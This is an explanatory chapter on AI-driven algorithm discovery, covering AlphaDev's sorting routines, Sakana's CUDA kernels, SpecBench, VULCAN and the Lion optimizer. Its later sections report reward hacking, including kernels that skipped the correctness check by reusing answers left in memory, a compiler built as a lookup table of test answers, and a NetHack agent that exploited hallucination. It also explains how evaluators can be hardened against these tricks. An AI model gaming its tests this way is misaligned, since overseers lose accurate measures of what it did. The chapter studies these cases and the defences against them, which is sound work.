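Another shortcut is to test only lists of 0s and 1s. By an old theorem, a sorting network that sorts all of these lists sorts every list. AlphaDev's programs are not quite sorting networks, however, because they can compare one pair of numbers and then move a different one. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. It returns 2, 2, 3, 4, which is in order but has an extra 2 in place of the 1. The researchers proved that the shortcut is safe for programs that meet an extra condition on how they move numbers after a tie. They used the shortcut to search for routines for six, seven and eight numbers, and the resulting routines were three, two and one instructions shorter than the human designs, respectively.

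### A shortcut that depends on an earlier step

AlphaDev saved its instruction in the three-number routine with what DeepMind calls the swap move. After the network has compared B with C, two comparisons remain. Together they should put these values in the three positions:

- first: min(A, B, C)
- second: max(min(A, C), B)
- third: max(A, C)

AlphaDev's version replaces the first of these with min(A, B) and leaves the others alone. The result is still correct because the earlier comparison has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so C can never be smaller than both A and B. Viewed without that comparison, the change looks wrong because C could be the smallest number.

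Suppose the numbers at this point are 3, 1, 2. B is 1 and C is 2, so the condition holds. AlphaDev's formulas give min(3, 1) = 1, then max(min(3, 2), 1) = 2, then max(3, 2) = 3, which is correct. Now suppose someone uses the fragment alone on 2, 3, 1. B is larger than C, and the formulas give 2, 3, 2, which loses the number 1. The original pair of comparisons would also fail to sort this list, giving 1, 3, 2, but it would keep all three numbers. In the complete routine, the earlier step turns 2, 3, 1 into 2, 1, 3, and the fragment then gives 1, 2, 3.

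In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) compare this step to AlphaGo's move 37 and say that it "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". Their blog post shows min(A, B, C) becoming min(A, B) without stating the condition, which the scientific paper gives in the text beside the formulas.

The programmer Justine Tunney (2023) ran into the problem almost immediately. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, she describes copying the published fragment into a working program and giving it 3, 1, 2. It returned 2, 1, 3. As she had transcribed it, the fragment required the second number to be larger than the third, the reverse of the arrangement above, but in her input it was smaller. She found the explanation in LLVM's code, where a comment says that the function assumes two of its three inputs are already in order. The function's name also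 includes the words "partially sorted".

Tunney also showed where the saved instruction had been by writing out the 18-instruction version and marking one line, which copies min(A, C) into the register holding A. The next steps compare min(A, C) with B. If B is smaller or equal, the program overwrites the copy with B. If B is larger, then C must also be larger than min(A, C), so min(A, C) is A, which was already in the register. The line therefore never changes the result. A reader can follow this argument in a few minutes, but the people who wrote sorting networks by hand had apparently missed it.

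The condition needs more care in the five-number routine, which uses the fragment three times on different groups of numbers. The last two numbers in each group must already be in order when the fragment runs. A reviewer can check this by following the earlier steps or by running the routine on all 541 orderings. Anyone who later moves a step has to check again. LLVM's developers simplified the sorting code in 2024, in a change called *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, and kept both the function and the comment.

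### The public review at LLVM

DeepMind's engineers worked out what AlphaDev's assembly programs did and, before submitting them to LLVM, rewrote them in C++, which people can read and compilers can translate for many kinds of processor. But the compiler then chose the final instructions, and the shortest assembly program did not always lead to the best C++. For five numbers, the engineers based their C++ on a 43-instruction program instead of the 42-instruction record because the resulting code ran more efficiently.

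Marco Gelmi (2022) of DeepMind submitted the code on 24 January 2022 under the title *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. His description stated that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. Branchless code never jumps to a different instruction depending on the result of a comparison. Processors predict which way such jumps will go so they can work ahead, and they lose time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often when the data is in random order.

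The first comments were mostly about speed. Arthur O'Dwyer, one of the reviewers, noticed poor results for lists of four but assumed that such short lists hardly mattered, and added that he had only glanced at the code. Gelmi explained that the results for four numbers were very good on random data and bad only where the benchmark sorted the same arrangement repeatedly, which made the branches in the old code easy to predict.

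Two weeks later, O'Dwyer found a more serious problem in the C++ version. Programmers can give the sort function their own rule for deciding which of two items comes first, and the new code was making unnecessary copies of that rule. LLVM already had a test that should have caught this. O'Dwyer asked Gelmi to find out why the test had missed the problem and to add one that would catch it.

The bigger concern was that such rules could make the branchless code slower than the old code. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but a program might sort customer numbers by looking up each customer's name, which is much slower. The branchless code makes more comparisons on average, so the extra lookups could easily take more time than it saves by avoiding jumps. It could also be slower for other kinds of data. In a test on numbers that might be missing, Gelmi's code took 14% longer than the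 old code to sort four items on an ARM processor.

Louis Dionne, another reviewer, wrote on 23 March that he was still trying to understand all the implications. He restated the problem with slow comparison rules, asked whether he had understood it correctly, and suggested using the new code only with simple comparisons. Gelmi agreed and made the change. AlphaDev's evaluator could not have detected this problem, because it had only sorted plain numbers in the usual order.

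Dionne also thought LLVM's existing tests of its sort function were lacking. While adding new ones, Gelmi noticed that the old tests checked only whether the output was in order, not whether it contained the same items as the input. A routine that turned 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4 would have passed. He added the missing check.

Nikolas Klauser committed the code to the library on 8 April 2022, after about ten weeks of review and more than a year before the paper appeared in *Nature*. Complete testing had shown that the routines could sort numbers, and nobody in these exchanges doubted it. The reviewers focused on where the library would use the routines and what the library's own tests had missed.

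### How much faster the library became

DeepMind reported speedups of up to 70% for sorting five numbers and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000, but the results in the supplement are more mixed. For lists of 262,144 items, the new code ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, depending on the chip and the type of number. The slowdown was for floating-point numbers on an Intel chip.

The 70% figure also has a different baseline from the instruction counts. It measures improvement over LLVM's old code, which had jumps, whereas AlphaDev's 17 instructions are compared with an 18-instruction sorting network that was already branchless. Engineers had studied fast branchless sorting well before AlphaDev. For example, Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders compared many versions of sorting networks for two to 16 items in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020).

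Ullrich and Hack's measurements suggest that removing the jumps accounts for nearly all of the gain. In their test, ordinary code that sorts three numbers with three "if" statements took 27.7 milliseconds. The same steps, written so that the compiler could avoid jumps, took 6.6 milliseconds and used 18 instructions. AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took 6.7 milliseconds. LLVM got a real improvement, but a programmer who knew the older work could have provided most of it.

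Instruction count is a reasonable guide to speed only for some programs. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this on large numbers of correct sorting programs. For branchless routines, the correlation between program length and running time was at least 0.98, so shorter programs were almost always faster. For routines that accept inputs of different lengths, and therefore need jumps, the correlation was 0.65 for up to three numbers, about zero for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. In a separate programming puzzle, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that ran about 12% faster than a 13-instruction human one because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

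The researchers therefore timed the variable-length routines directly. Other activity on a computer can disturb such short measurements, and nearly always makes a program look slower, so they ran the final programs on 100 machines and used the fifth percentile of the times, near the fast end. By this measure, AlphaDev's best routines took 4 to 6% less time than the human ones, a much smaller advantage than they had in instruction count.

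### Neri's shorter routine

Mankowitz and colleagues also said they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Within two months, the independent researcher Cassio Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, so it runs some of them more than once. The other has 15 instructions and no jumps. It turns the results of three comparisons into a position in a small table, which lists where each number should go.

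Neri's programs are correct, but they use kinds of instruction that AlphaDev's game did not include. Ullrich and Hack repeated the brute-force search with only copies, comparisons and conditional copies, and confirmed that 17 instructions is the minimum under those rules. The original claim was too broad because it did not state this restriction. For four numbers, the same method showed that the minimum is 28 instructions, the length of the ordinary sorting network, which is why AlphaDev only matched the human design.

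Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine, for which he claimed no originality. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, yet AlphaDev's version took between 1.06 and 1.29 times as long in his tests on several combinations of compiler and processor. Ullrich and Hack then compared programs from several sources. They included routines from the company mimicry, whose own report, *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), claimed further speedups of up to three times. For three numbers, their times in milliseconds were:

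| Routine | Alone | Inside quicksort | Inside mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest from exhaustive search | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| Slowest from exhaustive search | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| mimicry | 8.0 | 782 | 1,327 |
| Ordinary code with jumps | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |

Quicksort and mergesort are two standard ways of sorting long lists, and both call the short routine repeatedly. AlphaDev's routine is faster than Neri's when tested alone but slower inside either method, so their ranking depends on the test. The differences between the leading routines are also small. Ullrich and Hack picked the fastest routine from the exhaustive search by timing all 5,602 candidates, so some of its lead is probably luck. All 5,602 have the same number of instructions, yet the slowest takes nearly twice as long as the fastest, so length is a poor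 way to choose between programs that are already as short as possible.

Tests in complete sorting programs have been similarly mixed. Tunney wrote a quicksort that used the new routines for pieces of up to five numbers, and it sorted 255 megabytes per second on her computer. When she removed them and let a simple older method handle the short pieces, it sorted 275. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that adding the routines for three to five numbers made quicksort almost no faster on random data. Using all the routines for three to eight numbers made it about 1.25 times as fast for lists of 10,000, but the advantage shrank as the lists grew.

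### Other instructions

AlphaDev searched for the best program within a set of instructions that people had chosen. Modern processors also have vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once and can find the smaller or larger of two numbers in a single step. Ullrich and Hack used these minimum and maximum instructions to build conventional sorting networks, which were 9–18% faster than the best programs they had found with AlphaDev's instructions. A new search with the vector instructions increased the advantage to 21–28%.

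For long lists, the difference can be much larger. Tunney measured Google's vqsort, a quicksort that relies heavily on vector instructions, at 1,155 megabytes per second, more than four times the speed of her program with AlphaDev's routines. But vqsort adds about 24 kilobytes to a program, while AlphaDev's three-number routine takes up 42 bytes.

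## When a design passes its tests by exploiting them

AlphaDev's evaluator could run each sorting routine on every ordering of its inputs, so a routine with a perfect score had to be correct. Most programs accept far too many inputs for this, so their evaluators try only a small sample, which leaves room for reward hacking. In the best-known case, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for graphics chip programs in February 2025, then admitted two days later that some of the programs had bypassed the correctness check.

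### Why search finds the gaps

If a gap in the evaluator lets a candidate score highly with little work, that candidate will beat candidates that do the whole task, and the search will build later candidates from it.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a C compiler. The agents could see 46 tests, and the researchers held back another 299. One search produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The same search produced a 2,900-line program that compiled nothing. The agent had run the visible tests through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a table, where the program looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

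The table of answers was an obvious cheat, but an honest mistake that raises the score distorts the measurement just as much. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore judges cheating on evaluations by what the evaluator's designers intended, regardless of what the AI model understood. By that definition, a candidate can cheat without breaking any written rule, as the tokamak controller did when it put heavy strain on its machine.

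The problem is older than language models. GenProg, an evolutionary system, repaired faulty software by changing it until it passed its tests. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues reviewed its fixes by hand and found that most of the ones that passed the tests were wrong. Many did little more than delete code. Deleting the code that crashes is an easy way to pass a test for the crash, and the damage goes undetected if no other test checks what that code did.

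Evaluators for mathematical problems have gaps too. Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator was critical to AlphaEvolve's performance. One common difficulty is checking a condition that must hold at infinitely many points, such as a function never being negative, because a program that tests individual points can test only some of them. A program that tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would accept cos(20πx), which equals 1 at all of these points but −1 halfway between them. If negative values help the score, a search is likely to find functions like this. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a function that oscillates faster can still be negative between the grid points.

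The evaluator needs a guarantee about the function's values between the grid points. For example, no point is more than 0.05 from the grid, so if the function's slope never exceeds 10 and its value is at least 0.5 at every grid point, it can't become negative in between. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another account of work with AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

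An evaluator may also work well for years until a stronger search finds a flaw in it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in NetHack, a computer game about exploring a dungeon, where the task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier learning methods had often failed. A new agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, but it never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster keeps changing its appearance. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the evaluator counted this as success. Earlier methods had not found the trick, probably because they explored less of the game. AI agents that do research on AI safety have also found exploits in their own evaluators.

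### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of calculations at once, and nearly all large AI models run on such chips. A kernel is a program that carries out one step on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Most AI researchers use the ready-made kernels in the PyTorch library. A specialist can often write a faster kernel for a particular purpose in CUDA, chipmaker Nvidia's programming system, but few people have the skill.

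On 20 February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues) presented Sakana's attempt to automate this work. Language models first translated PyTorch code into a working CUDA kernel, and an evolutionary search then looked for faster versions. In each round, the models received up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, with a prompt to write four new ones. The evaluator timed each kernel and compared its output with PyTorch's.

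The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 operations ranging from single steps to whole neural networks. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times across those 186. But *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company's headline claim was a speedup of 10 to 100 times for common operations, including 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix.

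A speedup that large can be real if the baseline is poor. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales each row of the other matrix. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 17 million multiplications, while a program that treats the diagonal matrix like any other does about 69 billion. A reviewer who saw only the speedup couldn't tell this valid shortcut from a program that skipped necessary work.

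Sakana knew that its system could cheat, having already thrown out some early results because the kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. It then released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, which anyone with a suitable GPU could try. A reader, @main_horse, tried them and found that the system had cheated, or "essentially marked its own homework", as the newsletter Import AI (2025) put it. In a post of 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company thanked this reader and said that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

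Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later repair of the benchmark, describes a common exploit of this type. The evaluator runs PyTorch's version first, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. The candidate is then given the same memory for its output and writes nothing to it, so the evaluator compares PyTorch's answer with itself. The candidate is extremely fast because it does no work. An evaluator can prevent this by filling the memory with meaningless numbers before the candidate runs.

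Sakana apologised, repaired its evaluator and promised to revise the paper. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) followed in September with a new benchmark and a frank account of the old one. The team's newer system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times after they removed every task with a known loophole. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

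A few such kernels can dominate an average. If nine kernels are 1.2 times as fast as the baseline and one more appears to be 100 times as fast, the average speedup is about 11, while the median is still 1.2. The median in Sakana's first paper was therefore a better guide than its headline figure, although it would be too high if many of the kernels exploited the tests.

### A limit set by the hardware

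A reviewer can reject some results without reading the code, because the reported speed is higher than the hardware allows. Nvidia's H100, the GPU in Sakana's tests, can move at most about 3.35 terabytes per second to or from its main memory, so a kernel that has to move 1 gigabyte needs at least 0.3 milliseconds. If the evaluator reports 0.01 milliseconds, the data would have had to move at 100 terabytes per second, about 30 times the maximum. Either the kernel didn't move all the data or the timing is wrong.

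The chip's calculating speed sets a second limit. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. This takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, and the H100 can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the calculation needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the roughly 100 megabytes of data, which includes both matrices and the answer, takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the limit for the whole task is the larger figure, 0.14 milliseconds. Real kernels are slower because they never use the chip perfectly, and the lab suggests that even a result right at the limit deserves a closer look.

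These limits depend on assumptions that a reviewer has to check. The figure of 137 billion assumes ordinary matrix multiplication, and a single round of Strassen's method would save an eighth of the multiplications. A kernel can also beat the limit for main memory if its data is already in the H100's much faster on-chip memory, but that memory holds only about 50 megabytes, which is too small for a gigabyte of data.

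A cheating kernel can also stay within the limit. If a legitimate kernel takes 3 milliseconds and the limit is 0.3 milliseconds, a kernel that skips half the work might take 1.5 milliseconds and look like good engineering. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested the check on kernels that three OpenAI models wrote for 59 KernelBench tasks. The check flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than the limit, but this rarely happened because most of the cheating kernels were slower than that.

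### Fresh inputs, profiling and better tasks

To catch a kernel that stays within the limit, the evaluator has to make cheating harder or look at what the GPU is doing. The simplest measure is to change the inputs, because a kernel that reuses a stored answer, or numbers saved from the last run, will give the wrong result when the next input has the same size but different contents. KernelBench v0.1 can also draw inputs from several random distributions, including some that produce only positive values and some that occasionally produce very large ones.

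Changing the input size tests whether a kernel has overfitted to the sizes used in the search. On Sakana's new benchmark, robust-kbench, kernels for some simple operations were fast only at those sizes, but a kernel for a larger block of a neural network kept its advantage at new sizes. The overfitted kernels could still be useful to someone who needs only one of the original sizes.

Testing on fresh inputs doesn't expose an exploit if the right answer hardly depends on the input. Some KernelBench tasks produced only numbers close to zero. If every correct output is between −0.01 and 0.01, and the evaluator allows errors of up to 0.01, a program that always returns zero will pass. Another task took a list of numbers, turned them into proportions that add up to 1, and averaged the proportions. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the average is always 0.001. A program that returns 0.001 without using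 the input is correct, so the flaw is in the task.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks in early 2025 because of problems like these. The Stanford lab repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced only those it couldn't fix. It also enlarged many tasks, because some had taken only a few thousandths of a millisecond, so short that the time the GPU needs to start any kernel could hide differences between fast and slow ones. If starting takes 0.01 milliseconds, a kernel that then works for 0.002 milliseconds looks only slightly faster than one that works for 0.004. Enlarging a task that replaces negative numbers with zero increased its time from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

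Timing can also go wrong because a GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once. If a candidate kernel does its work in one queue while the evaluator times another, the answer can be correct but the measured running time wrong. Timing the kernel again in the same way would repeat the error, so robust-kbench uses more than one timing method.

A profiler records which kernels the GPU ran and how long each one took. It can expose a program that contains an impressive new kernel but never uses it and calls PyTorch's own version instead. Such a program produces correct output and may even be useful, but its speed is not evidence that the search can write good kernels.

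### Reading the code

The Stanford lab found that after it blocked the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. It therefore recommends carefully inspecting any kernel with a high score, even one that has passed every automatic check. A search can produce thousands of candidates, but reviewers can start with the few that somebody wants to use or announce.

Language models can do some of this reading. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned three models to spot different kinds of error, and the models were right 73 to 82% of the time on small sets of kernels. This is too unreliable for a final decision but good enough to choose which kernels to run. With the models' help, the share of valid kernels in one set of tasks rose from 55–70% to 80–85%.

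*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* gave a language model reviewer more information, including the original program and an estimate of how much work a legitimate kernel would have to do. The reviewer caught kernels that skipped a step, calculated only part of the answer or returned a stored result. For one version of the system with the strongest model, the average speedup was 2.85 times without the rejected kernels and 5.34 times with them. Part of the difference in such comparisons comes from programs that gave correct answers but only called existing library code. The researchers also noticed that once one attempt had used an exploit, later attempts tended to copy it. A reviewer who finds a suspicious kernel should therefore check related kernels too.

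Telling the models not to cheat had little reliable effect. When the researchers added such instructions for a weaker model, attempts that only called library code fell from 345 to 51 in one setup, but attempts that gamed the test rose from 50 to 95.

GSO, a benchmark in which language models speed up real software libraries, uses GPT-5 as a reviewer. GPT-5 compares each solution with an expert's and judges several times whether it games the benchmark, and the majority verdict is used. One case involved a library that can fetch rows of data much faster if the row numbers are consecutive. The expert's version checked the whole list, while a language model's version checked only the first, middle and last numbers. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, these are 0, 2 and 4, the same as in a consecutive list, so the program returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of the ones requested. The tests used consecutive,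 reversed and random lists and didn't expose the error, but someone reading the code could find it by considering the numbers that aren't checked.

Comments in code can also mislead a language model that reviews it. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another decided which skills they required. The first model began adding comments saying that a simple puzzle needed advanced skills, and the second repeated them. The researchers solved the problem by removing the comments before the second model saw the code. A human reviewer could likewise remove comments that explain why a program is so fast before reviewing it.

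### How common the problem is

Estimates vary widely because researchers count different things. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, the SpecBench team let three leading language models optimise 43 kernels, as well as programs for ten contest problems. The search measured only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete neural network and measured how fast the network trained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was faster alone but the network was no faster or failed to run, which happened 73.8% of the time. For the contest problems, 46.8% of the programs improved on the public tests but not on the full private set.

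These figures include many cases that most people wouldn't call cheating. If an operation takes 1% of training time, a legitimate kernel that doubles its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which normal timing variation can easily hide. A program that does well on the public contest tests and badly on the private ones may just have overfitted. The figures are still useful for deciding whether to trust a score, since they show how often an apparent improvement disappeared in more realistic use.

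GSO's reviewer looks for gaming in the code itself and gives lower figures. It classified about 30% of attempts as reward hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. To count as a success, an attempt must also come close to the expert's speedup. Crude tricks often weren't fast enough, so only 1 to 5% of all attempts were hacks that met both requirements.

Deliberate exploits such as the table of compiler answers were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test of its individual features but only 35% of the held-out tests, which combined them. Adding visible tests of such combinations reduced the gap between visible and held-out scores on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

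Human supervision doesn't remove gaps in the tests either. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote under continuous human supervision. It passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's held-out tests. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The well-known suite contained only valid programs.

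It is less clear whether longer searches and better models make the problem worse. In the ICLR paper, the share of kernel tasks with a false improvement rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, though some of that rise may reflect that more kernels had become faster by themselves. In SpecBench, longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, but stronger models had smaller gaps because they were better at building what the specification described. In the study with the OpenAI models, the strongest one returned stored answers far more often than the weaker ones, apparently because building a stored answer that passes the check takes some skill. Better models are better at both solving the task and finding exploits, so whether they exploit tests more often probably depends on how hard the task is to solve honestly.

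The newest evidence is more encouraging. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own supporting software, with versions kept or discarded based on a numerical grade. Agents using later versions cheated less on kernel tasks, although the grade didn't measure cheating and the selection didn't use those tasks. The researchers couldn't say which rewrites caused the improvement.

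Having a model review its own work did not reliably reduce reward hacking. The ICLR researchers set a fixed chance that, after each step, the model would look back over the search for signs of cheating. On kernels, the rate of reward hacking was 78.5% without these reviews, 81.6% with a 10% chance of a review, 61.5% with a 15% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance. There is no obvious reason why only the 15% setting would help, so the improvement may be luck. On the contest problems, the rate was 64.8% when the model did a review after every apparent improvement and 44.1% when it did not.

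### Fifty caching rules with the same error

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) reports an error in every program produced by one search for better caching rules. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again, and a caching rule determines what to remove when the cache is full. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write rules for a cache simulator over 50 rounds, showing the model the best earlier rules as examples.

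Each rule could store information about the items in the cache, such as how often the computer had used them. This information takes up memory, so the rule had to report its size, and the simulator subtracted that amount from the space available for data. When the researchers read the code, they found that all 50 rules underreported the size. Some reported 16 bytes per item but used up to 40.

Suppose a cache has 1.4 million bytes and each item takes 100 bytes. If the rule for removing items also keeps 40 bytes of metadata per item, the cache has room for 10,000 items. If the rule reports only 16 of those 40 bytes, the simulator lets in about 12,070. With a fifth more items, the cache will contain the requested item more often, even if the rule is no better at choosing what to remove. The advantage is much smaller when the items are large.

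The evaluator reported improvements of 3 to 5.1% over a simple rule that removes the oldest item first, and part of this improvement came from the extra space. The model may simply have miscounted, and nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone. Because the error raised the score, the search would not have filtered it out. The 50 cases are not independent, since later rules could copy the mistake from earlier ones. A reviewer who compared the rules only with each other would have seen nothing unusual.

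A more capable version of the system, which could explore the simulator's code and run its own tests, wrote ten more rules. None under-reported its memory, but several, including the best, overwrote information they were only supposed to read. The second-best had a fault that could make it release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. The evaluator missed this because the fault was in a function for deleting a particular item, and the tests never called that function.

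Dwivedula and colleagues responded by limiting what the search could change. In their new system, Vulcan, the language model writes only a short formula that ranks the items in the cache. Code written by people stores the notes, counts the memory and removes the items. The model must also write in a restricted language that doesn't let it allocate memory or create an endless loop, so a reviewer doesn't have to look for those faults. But when the researchers restricted the model further, letting it choose only among eight items that a standard rule had already picked out, the results were hardly better than the standard rule's. With Vulcan's wider limits, the search found rules that in some settings cut the share of failed lookups by up to half compared with existing rules.

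## Retesting discovered optimizers

A search can mislead reviewers even when no candidate exploits the evaluator. This often happens with optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. No proof can establish which optimizer will train a large network fastest, and one full-scale test may occupy hundreds of chips for days, so researchers search with small proxy tasks. The winner may have scored well because of luck or some peculiarity of the proxy, and its advantage over the old method may vanish once somebody tunes the old method properly. Lion, an optimizer that a program search at Google found in 2023, has faced all of these doubts.

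### One step of AdamW and one step of Lion

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The optimizer uses the gradient to calculate a change to each parameter. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

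One batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, so most optimizers also keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps a second average, of the squared gradients. For a parameter w with gradient g, and leaving out small corrections, it computes:

- m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
- v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
- w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Lion keeps only the momentum:

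- c = 0.9m + 0.1g
- w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
- m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay, Lion treats two very different parameters like this:

| | Parameter A | Parameter B |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum before the step | 1 | −0.0001 |
| Gradient | 2 | −0.0002 |
| c | 1.1 | −0.00011 |
| Change to the parameter | −0.0001 | +0.0001 |
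| Momentum after the step | 1.01 | −0.000101 |

A's gradient is 10,000 times as large as B's, yet both parameters move the same distance. The simplest optimizer would have moved A by 0.0002 and B by 0.00000002.

AdamW also evens out such differences, because it divides by the typical size of each parameter's gradients (√v), but it takes smaller steps when successive gradients partly cancel out. If a parameter's gradient alternates between 1 and −0.8, the average is 0.1 and √v is about 0.91, so AdamW moves the parameter by about 0.11 times the learning rate. Lion moves it by the full learning rate every time, however weak the evidence for that direction. Lion's steps also don't shrink as the gradient approaches zero, so it can keep overshooting the best value unless the learning rate falls.

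Specialists already knew of optimizers that use only the sign, and had reason to be wary of them. A hand-designed one from 2018, signSGD, had done worse than other methods at training image-recognition networks in its developers' tests.

### Search on small tasks, selection on larger ones

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started an evolutionary search from AdamW, written as a short program. Each program was a list of statements built from 45 mathematical functions. At each step, the search picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, copied the better one, and added, deleted or altered a statement in the copy. The altered copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

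The evaluator scored a program by using it to train a small network, which took at most 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. Each search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. About 89% were mathematically equivalent to earlier ones, so the search reused the earlier scores and tested only 20,000 to 30,000 programs. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

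The real training tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than these proxy tasks. To see whether progress carried over, the researchers also tested the best programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one search, results on the larger task began to worsen after only 15% of the run, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, this happened at about 90%, and that search produced a better optimizer. Half of the 50 searches began to overfit early, and those that overfitted later tended to find optimizers that worked better at scale.

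The researchers therefore selected programs in stages. Programs that did well on the proxy moved on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times larger. This takes much less compute than testing every promising program at full size, and it can remove programs that work only on small networks.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even if the small task represents the large one perfectly, the winner's score will usually be too high. Two training runs with the same optimizer give slightly different results because the network starts from random values and sees the data in a random order. This noise makes the best of 1,000 equally good candidates look, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. Any one score has about a 0.07% chance of landing that far above the true value, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 scores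 will is about 50%. For 25,000 candidates, roughly the number that Google's search tested, the average excess would be about 4.1 standard deviations.

If the standard deviation of measured accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good candidates will look about one point better than it is. Many claimed improvements in optimizers are no larger than that.

In practice, some candidates are better than others. If their true performance varies as much as the measurement error, on average half of the winner's measured lead over a typical candidate is real.

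Training new networks with the winning optimizer, from new random starts, removes this bias because the new errors are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. This works only if the retest comes after the final choice. If a reviewer retests ten equally good finalists and picks the one with the best new score, that score will again be too high, by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

Selecting optimizers in stages still lets some through by luck. An optimizer exactly as good as AdamW has an even chance of beating it in one noisy comparison. If 1,000 such optimizers entered a two-stage selection with one comparison per stage, about 250 would pass both stages.

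Rerunning a discovered optimizer on the same small task removes only the random error. If the task favours optimizers that learn quickly at first, it will favour them again. Only a different test, preferably longer and on a larger network, can reveal this bias.

### Reducing the program to a readable rule

The program that won the selection was much longer than Lion. Late in a search, about 70% of a typical program's statements had no effect on its output, and software could remove them automatically. After this removal, the winning program still had twelve statements, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which specialists would not expect in an optimizer.

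The researchers could simplify several of the twelve statements without changing what the program did. The program computed a hyperbolic cosine but overwrote the result in the next step without using it. Three other statements together found the sign of any nonzero number by squaring it, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result. For −0.3, this gives −0.3/0.3 = −1.

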